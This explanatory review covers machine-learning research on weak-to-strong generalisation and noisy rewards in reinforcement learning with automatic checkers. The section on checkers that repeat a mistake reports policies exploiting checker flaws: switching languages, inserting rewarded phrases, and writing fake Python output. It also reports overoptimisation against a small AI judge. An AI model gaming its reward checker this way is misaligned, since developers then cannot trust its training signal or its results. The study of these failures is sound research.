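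Early stopping looked more promising. The student often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen any example twice. Stopping at the step with the best accuracy on true labels raised PGR over the end of training by 15 points on the language tasks and about 5 points for reward models. But a developer relying on a weak supervisor lacks those true labels, and choosing the step by agreement with the weak labels lost 10 of the 15 points on the language tasks. The confidence loss provides some of the same benefit without true labels. When the gap between the two models was large and Burns and colleagues added this loss, the advantage of stopping on true labels rather than weak ones fell from 15 points to about 5.

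### Errors that a student can learn

Early stopping on image data prevents a network from memorising individual wrong labels. A student that gets worse during its first pass through the data is instead learning the general pattern of its supervisor's mistakes.

Suppose two supervisors each label 70% of questions correctly. The first makes random mistakes, so 70% of its labels are right on every kind of question. A student that learns the majority answer for each kind will be right everywhere, and with enough data its PGR approaches one. The second supervisor mislabels every question that contains a negation, which is 30% of them, and labels the rest correctly. A student that fits these labels perfectly scores 70% and has a PGR of zero, and more data brings it closer to that result.

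Loss correction makes the second case worse. For a flip rate of 30%, the correction multiplies the loss on each recorded label by 1.75 and subtracts 0.75 times the loss on the opposite label. On questions with a negation, every recorded label is wrong, so the student moves towards the wrong answer faster than in plain training. Noisy-label theory can't solve this, because the right answer never appears in the labels on those questions. The student can get them right only if it learned something about negation in pretraining.

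Burns and colleagues used science questions to compare supervisor mistakes that are easy to imitate with random ones. They fixed the features of a language model and trained only a last layer. Some supervisors used a subset of the student's features, which made their mistakes easy to imitate, and the students were hardly more accurate than these supervisors. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisors' labels, the students were far more accurate than the labels they trained on.

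Another test made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, in a sentence beginning "I think this is". Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, which helps explain the good results on language tasks. People may be easier to imitate than a small language model, because future models will have been trained on a great deal of human writing. Burns and colleagues therefore expect human supervision to give somewhat worse results than they found.

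### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21. Two tests that take the size of each difference into account gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so neither result was significant at the usual 5% level. If both methods were equally likely to win on each dataset, the confidence loss would win at least 16 of 21 only about 1.3% of the time, so its five defeats must have been by larger margins than its typical win. A small average effect is also roughly what one would expect from the original study for two models this close in size.

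EleutherAI also tried sample selection with TopoFilter, an image-classification method that keeps examples whose labels fit those of their neighbours in the network's feature space. EleutherAI applied it to the strong model's features and usually removed about 10% of the data. This did worse overall than training on all the data, as did two simpler filters and replacing the weak labels with a simple classifier's predictions. Filters that compare neighbours miss a supervisor's systematic errors, as SelectiveRM does.

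Training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's answers did not consistently help either. EleutherAI concluded that developers need labels more reliable than those from ordinary human supervision, at least to check whether a student has generalised as intended.

### Reversing the loss

More recent work has revisited noise-tolerant losses with better results than generalised cross-entropy gave. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, swap the roles of student and supervisor in the KL divergence. The reverse KL loss is

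p · log(p/w) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − w))

For a single example, both losses are lowest when p equals w. When similar examples have different weak labels, the usual loss leads to the average of the labels, while the reverse loss averages their log-odds, which gives confident labels more influence. For weak labels of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.99, the usual loss is lowest at p = 0.60 and the reverse loss at p = 0.78. The reverse loss is an improvement if the supervisor is usually right when it is confident. But a few confident mistakes can do more damage, and Yao and colleagues warn that the reverse loss may amplify extreme noise.

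They also test reverse cross-entropy, which simplifies to

−p · log(w/(1 − w)) + a constant

For a weak label of 0.9, reverse cross-entropy is 2.2 · (1 − p) plus a constant. The symmetric sigmoid loss for a "yes" label is 1 − p, so reverse cross-entropy is that loss multiplied by a weight that grows with the supervisor's confidence, plus a constant.

Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 reward models for helpfulness or harmlessness on 4,000 weakly labelled pairs. Reverse KL beat the usual KL loss in all 12 combinations of models and data, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. Even the largest model, with about 1.5 billion weights, was small by current standards.

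They also prove that, under certain conditions, a student trained with reverse KL must beat its supervisor:

KL(truth, student) ≤ KL(truth, supervisor) − KL(student, supervisor)

The theorem guarantees that the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. It assumes unlimited data and a student that trains only its last layer, on features good enough to express the truth exactly. If the student can also copy the supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, the disagreement is zero and the theorem guarantees no improvement. In the experiments, students trained with the reverse losses did worse than their supervisors in 2 of the 12 combinations.

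*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a different case, in which the student starts from random weights and has to learn its own features from the weak labels.

### Using only some of the weak labels

A strong model that can already answer a question correctly doesn't need a weaker model's label for it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model's own answer to a question will be correct. If the predicted chance is above 80%, the strong model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weaker model's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

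They also compared several losses, with Qwen-14B as the student. The table gives PGR in per cent on three sets of questions.

| Method | GPT-2 supervisor: SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B supervisor: SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Confidence loss | 61.0 | −10.8 | 27.5 | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 |
| Reverse KL | 48.1 | 5.5 | 30.7 | 50.0 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
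| Selective labels | 64.8 | 14.9 | 35.2 | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

The confidence loss beat plain training in four of six columns and left the student below its supervisor in one. Reverse KL gave smaller gains on SciQ but beat plain training in every column, which supports the findings of Yao and colleagues on a larger model. The selective method did best in every column, but its classifier learned from true labels on other question sets, which the other methods in the table did not use. Without the classifier, PGR on CosmosQA with the Qwen-1.8B supervisor fell to 21.1%, no better than plain training.

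Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, judge the supervisor's answers instead. They train a small network to predict from the supervisor's hidden state whether its answer is correct, and keep only the answers rated most likely to be correct. For general-knowledge questions, they trained the network on MMLU, a large set of exam questions with known answers, then used it to filter the supervisor's answers to five other question sets. About 98% of the answers they kept were correct. The table shows the students' average accuracy.

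| Training of the student | OLMo2-1B supervises OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-0.6B supervises Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Random weak labels | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Labels the supervisor is most confident in | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| Labels the trust network accepts | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| True labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

Trust filtering worked almost as well as true labels, while selecting by the supervisor's confidence again made little difference. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", which is measured from the untrained student's score, instead of PGR, which is measured from the supervisor's. For OLMo2-13B, recovery was 12% with random weak labels and 96% with trust-filtered ones. The supervisor scored only 43.1%, so the untrained student would already have a PGR of 81%. PGR can therefore make weak supervision look effective even when the student learned almost nothing from it.

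In chess, filtering weak labels with the trust network sometimes led to better students than true labels did. Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on filtered moves from Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 39.9% after training on the same number of puzzles with the correct moves. The filter favoured easier puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the student on the correct moves for the puzzles the filter had chosen, it scored 43.6%, so nearly all the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. A chain of students, each supervising the next, raised the score to 48.2%.

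The trust network works less well when the type of task changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. The main comparison also doesn't include a student trained directly on the labelled MMLU questions, so it doesn't show whether those true labels are more useful for training a filter or for training the student.

### Preference labels from small models

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, report that a small model's preference labels are as good as human ones. They trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million weights, on human labels for half of HH-RLHF. It then labelled the other half, and larger student models learned from those labels with DPO. A separate reward model scored the 13-billion-weight student's responses 6.91 on average, compared with 6.69 for a student trained on human labels. With GPT-4 as the judge, the two kinds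 of student were about equal.

The weak labels agreed with the human ones on only 60.6% of pairs. Most disagreements were between responses of similar quality, and the separate reward model agreed with the small model in 44.3% of all disagreements. A model trained on many human labels can average out individual annotators' mistakes, so its labels may be better than their agreement with single human labels suggests. Tao and Li therefore question whether Burns and colleagues should have measured reward models by accuracy on human labels.

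But the scores in their own test hardly depend on label quality. The smallest student scored between 4.78 and 4.91 whether its supervisor had 125 million, 1.3 billion or 8 billion weights. Even a student trained only on pairs where the weak label contradicted the human one scored 4.01, far above the untrained model's 2.2. Much of that gain probably came from the supervised training before DPO, in which the student learns to write the chosen responses. Any reasonable response teaches it how to hold a dialogue, even if people preferred the other one. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that two sets of labels are equally good.

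Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, extend this approach by weighting each pair's loss by

2 · (σ(reward difference) − 0.5)

where the reward difference comes from the small model. A pair on which it is 70% sure gets a weight of 0.4, and one on which it is undecided gets zero. They report that students trained this way, using human labels for 20 to 30% of the data, outperformed students trained with DPO on human labels for all of it. Training on only the most confident 30% of weak labels also beat training on all of them. Confidence filtering did little for Burns and colleagues once labels were 70 to 80% correct, but it helped with labels of about 60% accuracy, which is close to the agreement rate that Tao and Li found. The results come from single training runs with a reward model as the judge.

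The confidence loss has given mixed results on preference data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion weights on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion, using six preference datasets and two model families. On test pairs from the same dataset, the confidence loss beat plain training in 6 of 12 cases. PGR was of little use because the supervisor was often almost as accurate as the ceiling. In one case, the student was 1.2 points more accurate than its supervisor, but its PGR was 1,537% because the supervisor and the ceiling differed by less than 0.1 points.

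Their own method, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its hidden states move away from those of the pretrained model. They compared it with other forms of regularisation by training Llama models on HelpSteer3, a set of helpfulness comparisons. The table shows the student's lead over its supervisor in percentage points on HelpSteer3 and on two datasets that neither model had trained on.

| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic's helpfulness data | UltraFeedback |
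|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Smaller LoRA adapters | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Penalty on distance from the starting weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| ANCHOR | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

All four kinds of regularisation improved results on the unfamiliar datasets, although regularisation had failed for Burns and colleagues, who mostly tested on data like the training data. These improvements come from only one combination of models and training data. With Qwen models trained on the same dataset, the ANCHOR student did worse than its supervisor on Anthropic's data.

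Weak labels also accounted for little of the shortfall on unfamiliar datasets. Across all the experiments, students with plain training scored an average of 6.4 points below the ceiling on these datasets, and Le and colleagues attribute only 1.2 of those points to the weak labels. Most of the other 5.2 points remained when the student trained on true labels from the original dataset.

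## Do noisy-label corrections work when an automatic checker gives the reward?

An automatic checker can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Unit tests miss bugs in cases they don't cover, and AI judges accept some wrong answers because they are persuasively worded. Rule-based checkers often reject right answers, and *TinyV* (2025) gives an example that two standard mathematics checkers both reject. Loss correction works for these errors with almost the same algebra, but GRPO cancels most of the correction's effect. The corrections also assume that errors are random, but the most damaging errors are the ones a checker makes repeatedly.

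### The corrected reward

Let p be the false-positive rate, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and q the false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a correct one. The recorded reward r is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, so it averages 1 − q for correct answers and p for wrong ones. Subtracting p brings the average for wrong answers to zero and leaves 1 − p − q for correct ones. Dividing by that amount gives

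corrected reward = (r − p) / (1 − p − q)

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, an accepted answer earns 1.286 and a rejected one −0.143. The averages are then the true rewards:

correct answers: 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1

wrong answers: 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0

rDPO makes the matching correction for preference pairs, and CleanRM uses the same formula with separate rates for each response. The correction also has the same cost, because it stretches the gap between accepted and rejected answers from 1 to 1.43 and so doubles the variance of the reward.

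Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction. They also propose a forward correction, which needs only q. It gives accepted answers a weight of q and rejected answers a weight of q − 1. With the same error rates, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. They average zero for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong answers less likely and pushes the policy in the direction that true rewards would. p affects only the strength of the push. To estimate q during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck answers that the rule-based checker rejected.

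In the reported experiments, both corrections beat uncorrected training across the mathematics models and datasets tested. The forward correction converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

### Why GRPO cancels most of the correction

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change the advantages. In the earlier example, where two of eight responses were accepted, each accepted response had an advantage of 1.73. The corrected rewards for that group have a mean of 0.214 and a standard deviation of 0.619, which gives the same advantage, (1.286 − 0.214) / 0.619 = 1.73. The forward weights also leave the advantages unchanged if they replace the rewards before this step, because each weight is the recorded reward minus 0.8.

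The variant Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1.43. This is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel a constant factor in the gradient, so the correction's main remaining effect may be the weaker KL penalty.

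*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cancellation by changing the divisor. It computes the variance of the corrected rewards, subtracts the part that checker errors add, and divides by the square root of the rest, which estimates the standard deviation of the true rewards. This restores the extra weight that GRPO normally gives to very hard and very easy problems, which checker errors reduce. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, errors shrink GRPO's average update to 70% of its error-free size on a problem the policy solves half the time, but to 45% on one it solves 5% of the time and 36% on one it solves 95% of the time.

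Small groups make the estimate unreliable. If the checker accepts seven of eight responses, the estimated variance is about −0.09. A variance can't be negative, so the method substitutes a small positive constant.

### Gains of up to 6.7 points

El Mansouri and colleagues also tested the correction with reward models in place of exact checkers, converting each score into an accept or a reject. To estimate p and q, they set aside 20% of GSM8K's training problems and altered the numbers in half of the correct solutions. One reward model, AceMath-7B, accepted 2% of the altered solutions and rejected 39% of the correct ones. The other, an 8-billion-weight Llama model, accepted 22% and rejected 32%. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to detect than changed numbers, so the true p could be higher. The table gives accuracy after training, in per cent.

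| Algorithm and policy | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 8B | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Dr. GRPO, Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Dr. GRPO, Llama-3.2-1B | Llama 8B | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Dr. GRPO, Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-0.6B | Llama 8B | 76.5 | 79.1 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 72.4 | 75.2 |

The largest gain was 6.7 points. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the two policies gained 1.5 and 0.1 points.

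The GRPO results may be partly due to chance. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried correcting the rewards while keeping GRPO's usual divisor, which gave 72.8% and 73.1%. Their proof shows that this version has exactly the same advantages as plain GRPO, so any difference between the two must come from random variation or an unintended difference between runs. They instead interpret the drop from 76.5% to 72.8% as evidence that the method needs both parts. Variation of that size could also produce the full method's gains of under three points.

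The evidence for Dr. GRPO is more consistent. When El Mansouri and colleagues added random errors at known rates, the correction improved accuracy in all 16 combinations of model, dataset and error rates. However, the correction only multiplies the advantages by a constant in this setting, so retuning the KL penalty and learning rate might have achieved the same improvement. The main comparisons don't test this. In one case, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% after training on perfect rewards. Removing bias can't explain why the corrected model did better than the one trained on perfect rewards, which suggests that the settings for training on perfect rewards were not the best available.

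### Does noise change the speed or the outcome?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether checker errors merely slow learning or change where it ends. They analyse a policy that can give good or bad answers to a prompt. Let b be the probability of a bad answer and s the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. The average advantage of a good answer exceeds that of a bad one by J/s, where

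J = 1 − p − q

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. In the simplest version of the model, b changes at the rate

db/dt = −η · (J/s) · b²(1 − b)²

where η is proportional to the learning rate. If J is positive, b falls towards zero however noisy the checker is. If J is zero, b has no tendency to move, and if J is negative, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues therefore conclude that noise affects the rate of learning but not its fate as long as J stays positive.

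False negatives can still make b fall much more slowly. With a perfect checker, b eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², so reducing it tenfold means training for about three times as long. With any false negatives, it falls in proportion to 1/t, and the same reduction means training for ten times as long. Once nearly all answers are correct, a perfect checker's rewards hardly vary, so dividing by their standard deviation amplifies the few remaining differences and speeds up learning. False negatives remove this late acceleration by keeping the rewards varied, while false positives alone leave it in place.

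To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks and added artificial errors to the checker. Accuracy on separate problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theory predicted.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise strictly lowers GRPO's final accuracy when the KL penalty is fixed, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. But their formula multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by exp(J/(βs)). With J = 0.7 and β = 0.01, that factor is at least exp(140), so the predicted loss is negligible for any problem the policy can sometimes solve. The losses they measured are more likely to come from limited training or other features of the runs.

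More computing power does not easily close the gap between training with noisy rewards and training with clean ones. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on GSM8K, adding random errors to the rewards and varying the number of responses per prompt. Extra responses brought sharply diminishing returns, and the gap persisted. False negatives reduced accuracy faster than false positives, which fits the slower tail in Rad and colleagues' equation. However, sampling more responses makes each update more precise without adding updates, so the experiment is only an indirect test of a theory about long training.

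### Why the experiments disagree

Early results were encouraging. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped 40% of the rewards at random while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. The model's accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when trained on clean rewards. With p = q = 0.4, J is 0.2, so the theory also predicts improvement.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report similar tolerance in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems with three unit tests each, after checking that the reference solutions passed every test. Their main experiment flips the results for a whole group of responses at once, with a fresh random draw each time a problem comes up. Late in training, the average test score was within one point of the score from clean training at flip rates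 up to 20%, about two points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss at that rate could be larger than one point.

Flipping every reward in a group is an unusually mild error. It reverses the sign of every advantage but not its size, so at a flip rate of ε the average update is 1 − 2ε times the clean one. Flipping the rewards of individual responses, or the results of individual unit tests, distorts how the responses in a group compare with each other. At a rate of 10%, these flips lowered final scores by two to five points for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, while whole-group flips barely lowered them. Most settings were run only once or twice.

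*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the claim that RLVR is robust to noisy data. Zhu and Kang re-examined a dataset in which earlier researchers had replaced every reference answer with a supposedly wrong one from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on it had seemed to work nearly as well as training on correct answers. When Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these answers, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form.

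They then removed correct answers from the dataset by having GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem, comparing the recorded answers with that list using rules and an AI judge, and inspecting samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the data. A final sample of 100 contained no correct answers, so with 95% confidence, less than about 3% of the remaining answers were correct. Training on the cleaned set of 12,769 wrong answers gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding any answer in the right format. Given repeated attempts at each problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained model, the kind of loss of variety that Flat-RLVR tries to prevent.

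Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with SQL database queries, and found that 372 of the queries were wrong. Training on the original queries gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on corrected ones, across five models with 32 to 685 billion weights.

| Study | Model and task | Errors | Loss compared with clean training |
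|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40% of rewards flipped at random | 3 points |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | Random, p = 0.1 and q = 0.2 | 12.8 points |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | Random, p = 0.1 and q = 0.2 | 1.8 points |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | 30% of groups flipped at random | 2 points |
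| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% of responses flipped at random | 2 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 10% of reference answers wrong | 1.5 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | All reference answers wrong | 8.5 to 10 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Five models, SQL | 62% of reference queries wrong | 5.7 to 12.1 points |

The conflict is partly about wording. One group calls a loss of two points at 30% noise "good enough", while another counts a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise as evidence against robustness. Data quality also contributes, since correct answers in a dataset of supposedly wrong ones make noise look harmless.

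The type of error explains more. Random flips vary each time a problem comes up, so correct answers still earn more reward on average, but a wrong reference answer causes the same error every time. The checker then rejects every correct answer to that problem, so q is 1, p is the share of wrong answers that match the recorded one, and J is −p. A dataset with half its reference answers wrong therefore mixes problems where J is 1 with problems where J is zero or negative. Applied to each problem separately, Rad and colleagues' theory predicts learning on the correctly labelled problems and harm on many of the mislabelled ones.

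This also explains why corrections with a single pair of error rates don't help. Zhu and Kang trained on data with 50% wrong answers using five algorithms meant to improve on GRPO, including PGFC, Cai and colleagues' forward correction. The other four change how GRPO normalises advantages, clips updates or chooses groups of responses. None beat plain GRPO by more than two points on all benchmarks at once, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data. PGFC did no better even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate, because it can't make a negative J positive on a mislabelled problem without also reversing the signal on the correctly labelled ones. On the SQL data, PGFC gave no consistent gain over GRPO and did significantly worse with one model.

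Consistency isn't the whole explanation, because El Mansouri and colleagues found a 12.8-point loss from random errors. Their two similarly sized models reacted very differently to the same error rates, so the outcome also depends on the model and the training settings.

### Checkers that repeat a mistake

A checker can also have a fixed weakness that a policy learns to exploit. Egashira and colleagues studied this with sums of decimal numbers, where they could compute the true answer exactly. With a perfect checker, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B both improved from about 20% accuracy to 90%. They then built particular mistakes into the checker.

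Consistent false negatives only delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formula marker, the models stopped using the marker and then improved as usual. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English didn't stop them from improving. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector fail. The models could avoid these errors by changing how they wrote their answers, but that wouldn't help if a checker rejected every answer to some kind of question.

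Consistent false positives did lasting damage. Training plateaued with a checker that accepted any answer close to the true one, because within about 50 steps nearly every response earned full reward and the groups of responses no longer provided a learning signal. Training also plateaued with a checker that accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". With a checker that accepted any response containing "python", accuracy collapsed almost to zero as the model learned to write Python-like code and invent its output.

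The collapse shows a limit of Youden's index, J. This checker never rejected a correct answer, so J = 1 − p, where p is the fraction of bad answers that pass. J therefore could not be negative, yet the policy got worse. In Rad and colleagues' simple model, all bad answers are equally likely to pass. Here the policy could move from bad answers that fail to bad answers that always pass, and p rose from near zero to near one during training.

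To predict which weaknesses are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues measured how well responses containing a phrase scored under the true checker, relative to other responses to the same problem. Rewarding a phrase that was common at the start of training and associated with below-average responses caused collapse. If the phrase was associated with above-average responses, accuracy reached a plateau. Rare phrases associated with poor responses usually faded before they did harm.

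A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of training results. A checker that accepted near misses only above the true answer, or only below it, accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted both, but it led to worse results. The one-sided errors trained the model to overestimate or underestimate every sum.

Using a perfect checker on every tenth step mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using one on every second step. The models usually kept the phrase that the faulty checker rewarded but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every answer and had no further effect, so the models learned only from the perfect checker.

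Plesner and colleagues saw a similar contrast with AI judges that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. Training with a 30-billion-weight judge gave a final test score of 0.869, close to the 0.884 from clean training. With a 4-billion-weight judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect ones. The decline with the smaller judge looks like reward overoptimisation, although each judge had only one run.

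### Robustness depends on the model and the subject

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They replaced the reference answers to some problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Corrupting up to 30% of the answers had little effect in most settings. Qwen kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% of answers corrupted. Llama's results in those subjects, and Qwen's on graph puzzles, were worse when 50% or more were corrupted.

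They attribute the difference to what the models learned before reinforcement learning, when Qwen had been trained on much more mathematics than Llama. When trained on only eight problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took about 300 steps to reach its highest training reward and improved on other problems throughout. Llama-3.2-3B took 55 steps and improved much less. Its correct answers more often followed reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. In mathematics, Llama also earned almost the same training reward at every corruption level, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

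An experiment by Rahman and colleagues also supports this explanation. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Reinforcement learning with 70% of the answers corrupted then improved the model's results on new problems. It brought no meaningful gain when the model had been trained only on the worked solutions.

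These results conflict less with Zhu and Kang's than they first appear to. Rahman and colleagues report that Qwen still improves under heavy corruption, while Zhu and Kang measure how much worse it does than with clean training. Rahman and colleagues also kept only problems that the model could already solve sometimes, between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. And if their checker sometimes marked correct answers wrong, the real corruption rate was below 70%.

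### Online Label Refinement

If a model can often find the right answer despite a wrong label, its own answers can help correct the label. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called Online Label Refinement (OLR). The paper calls a wrong label inactive if the policy never produces that answer, in which case every response gets zero reward and the problem is wasted. It calls the label active if the policy sometimes produces the wrong answer, because training then makes that answer more likely.

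They then trained Qwen3-4B on data with half the labels wrong and tracked the majority answer, the one the model gave most often to each problem. Early in training, the share of problems with a correct majority answer rose at a similar pace for correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. Later, the mislabelled problems fell behind. This pattern resembles early learning in image classifiers but arises differently. Learning from correctly labelled problems also improves the model's reasoning on mislabelled ones, until the wrong labels begin to pull it away from correct answers.

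OLR uses the early period as follows:

1. Train normally for a few epochs, recording the majority answer to each problem and the share of responses that gave it.
2. Fit a straight line to that share over time and check that it is rising.
3. Check that the current majority answer is also the one that has most often been in the majority.
4. If both conditions hold, use the majority answer as the new label. Otherwise keep the original.

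Yang and colleagues tested OLR on 800 mathematics problems with 10 to 90% wrong labels. When the wrong labels were inactive, OLR raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 44.5% to 44.9% at 10% noise, from 38.7% to 44.4% at 30%, and from 36.1% to 44.9% at 50%. The average gain over all noise levels was 3.6 points, so OLR must have helped much less at 70% and 90% than at 30% and 50%. When the wrong labels were active, the average gain was 3.9 points.

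Unlike a correction based on error rates, the method treats each problem separately and can replace a label that would be wrong every time. It also doesn't need a fixed list of possible labels, which many noisy-label methods for classifiers require but mathematics problems don't have.

OLR's weakness is that it relies on majority answers. Its supporting theorem assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label. That assumption probably fails for many problems in Zhu and Kang's dataset, where the model itself produced the wrong labels and earned rewards far more easily than on clean data. OLR can also overwrite a correct label if the model grows steadily more confident in a mistake. When Rahman and colleagues used the majority answer as the sole source of reward, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved. A general-purpose Qwen model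 trained on science questions improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged on a single answer.
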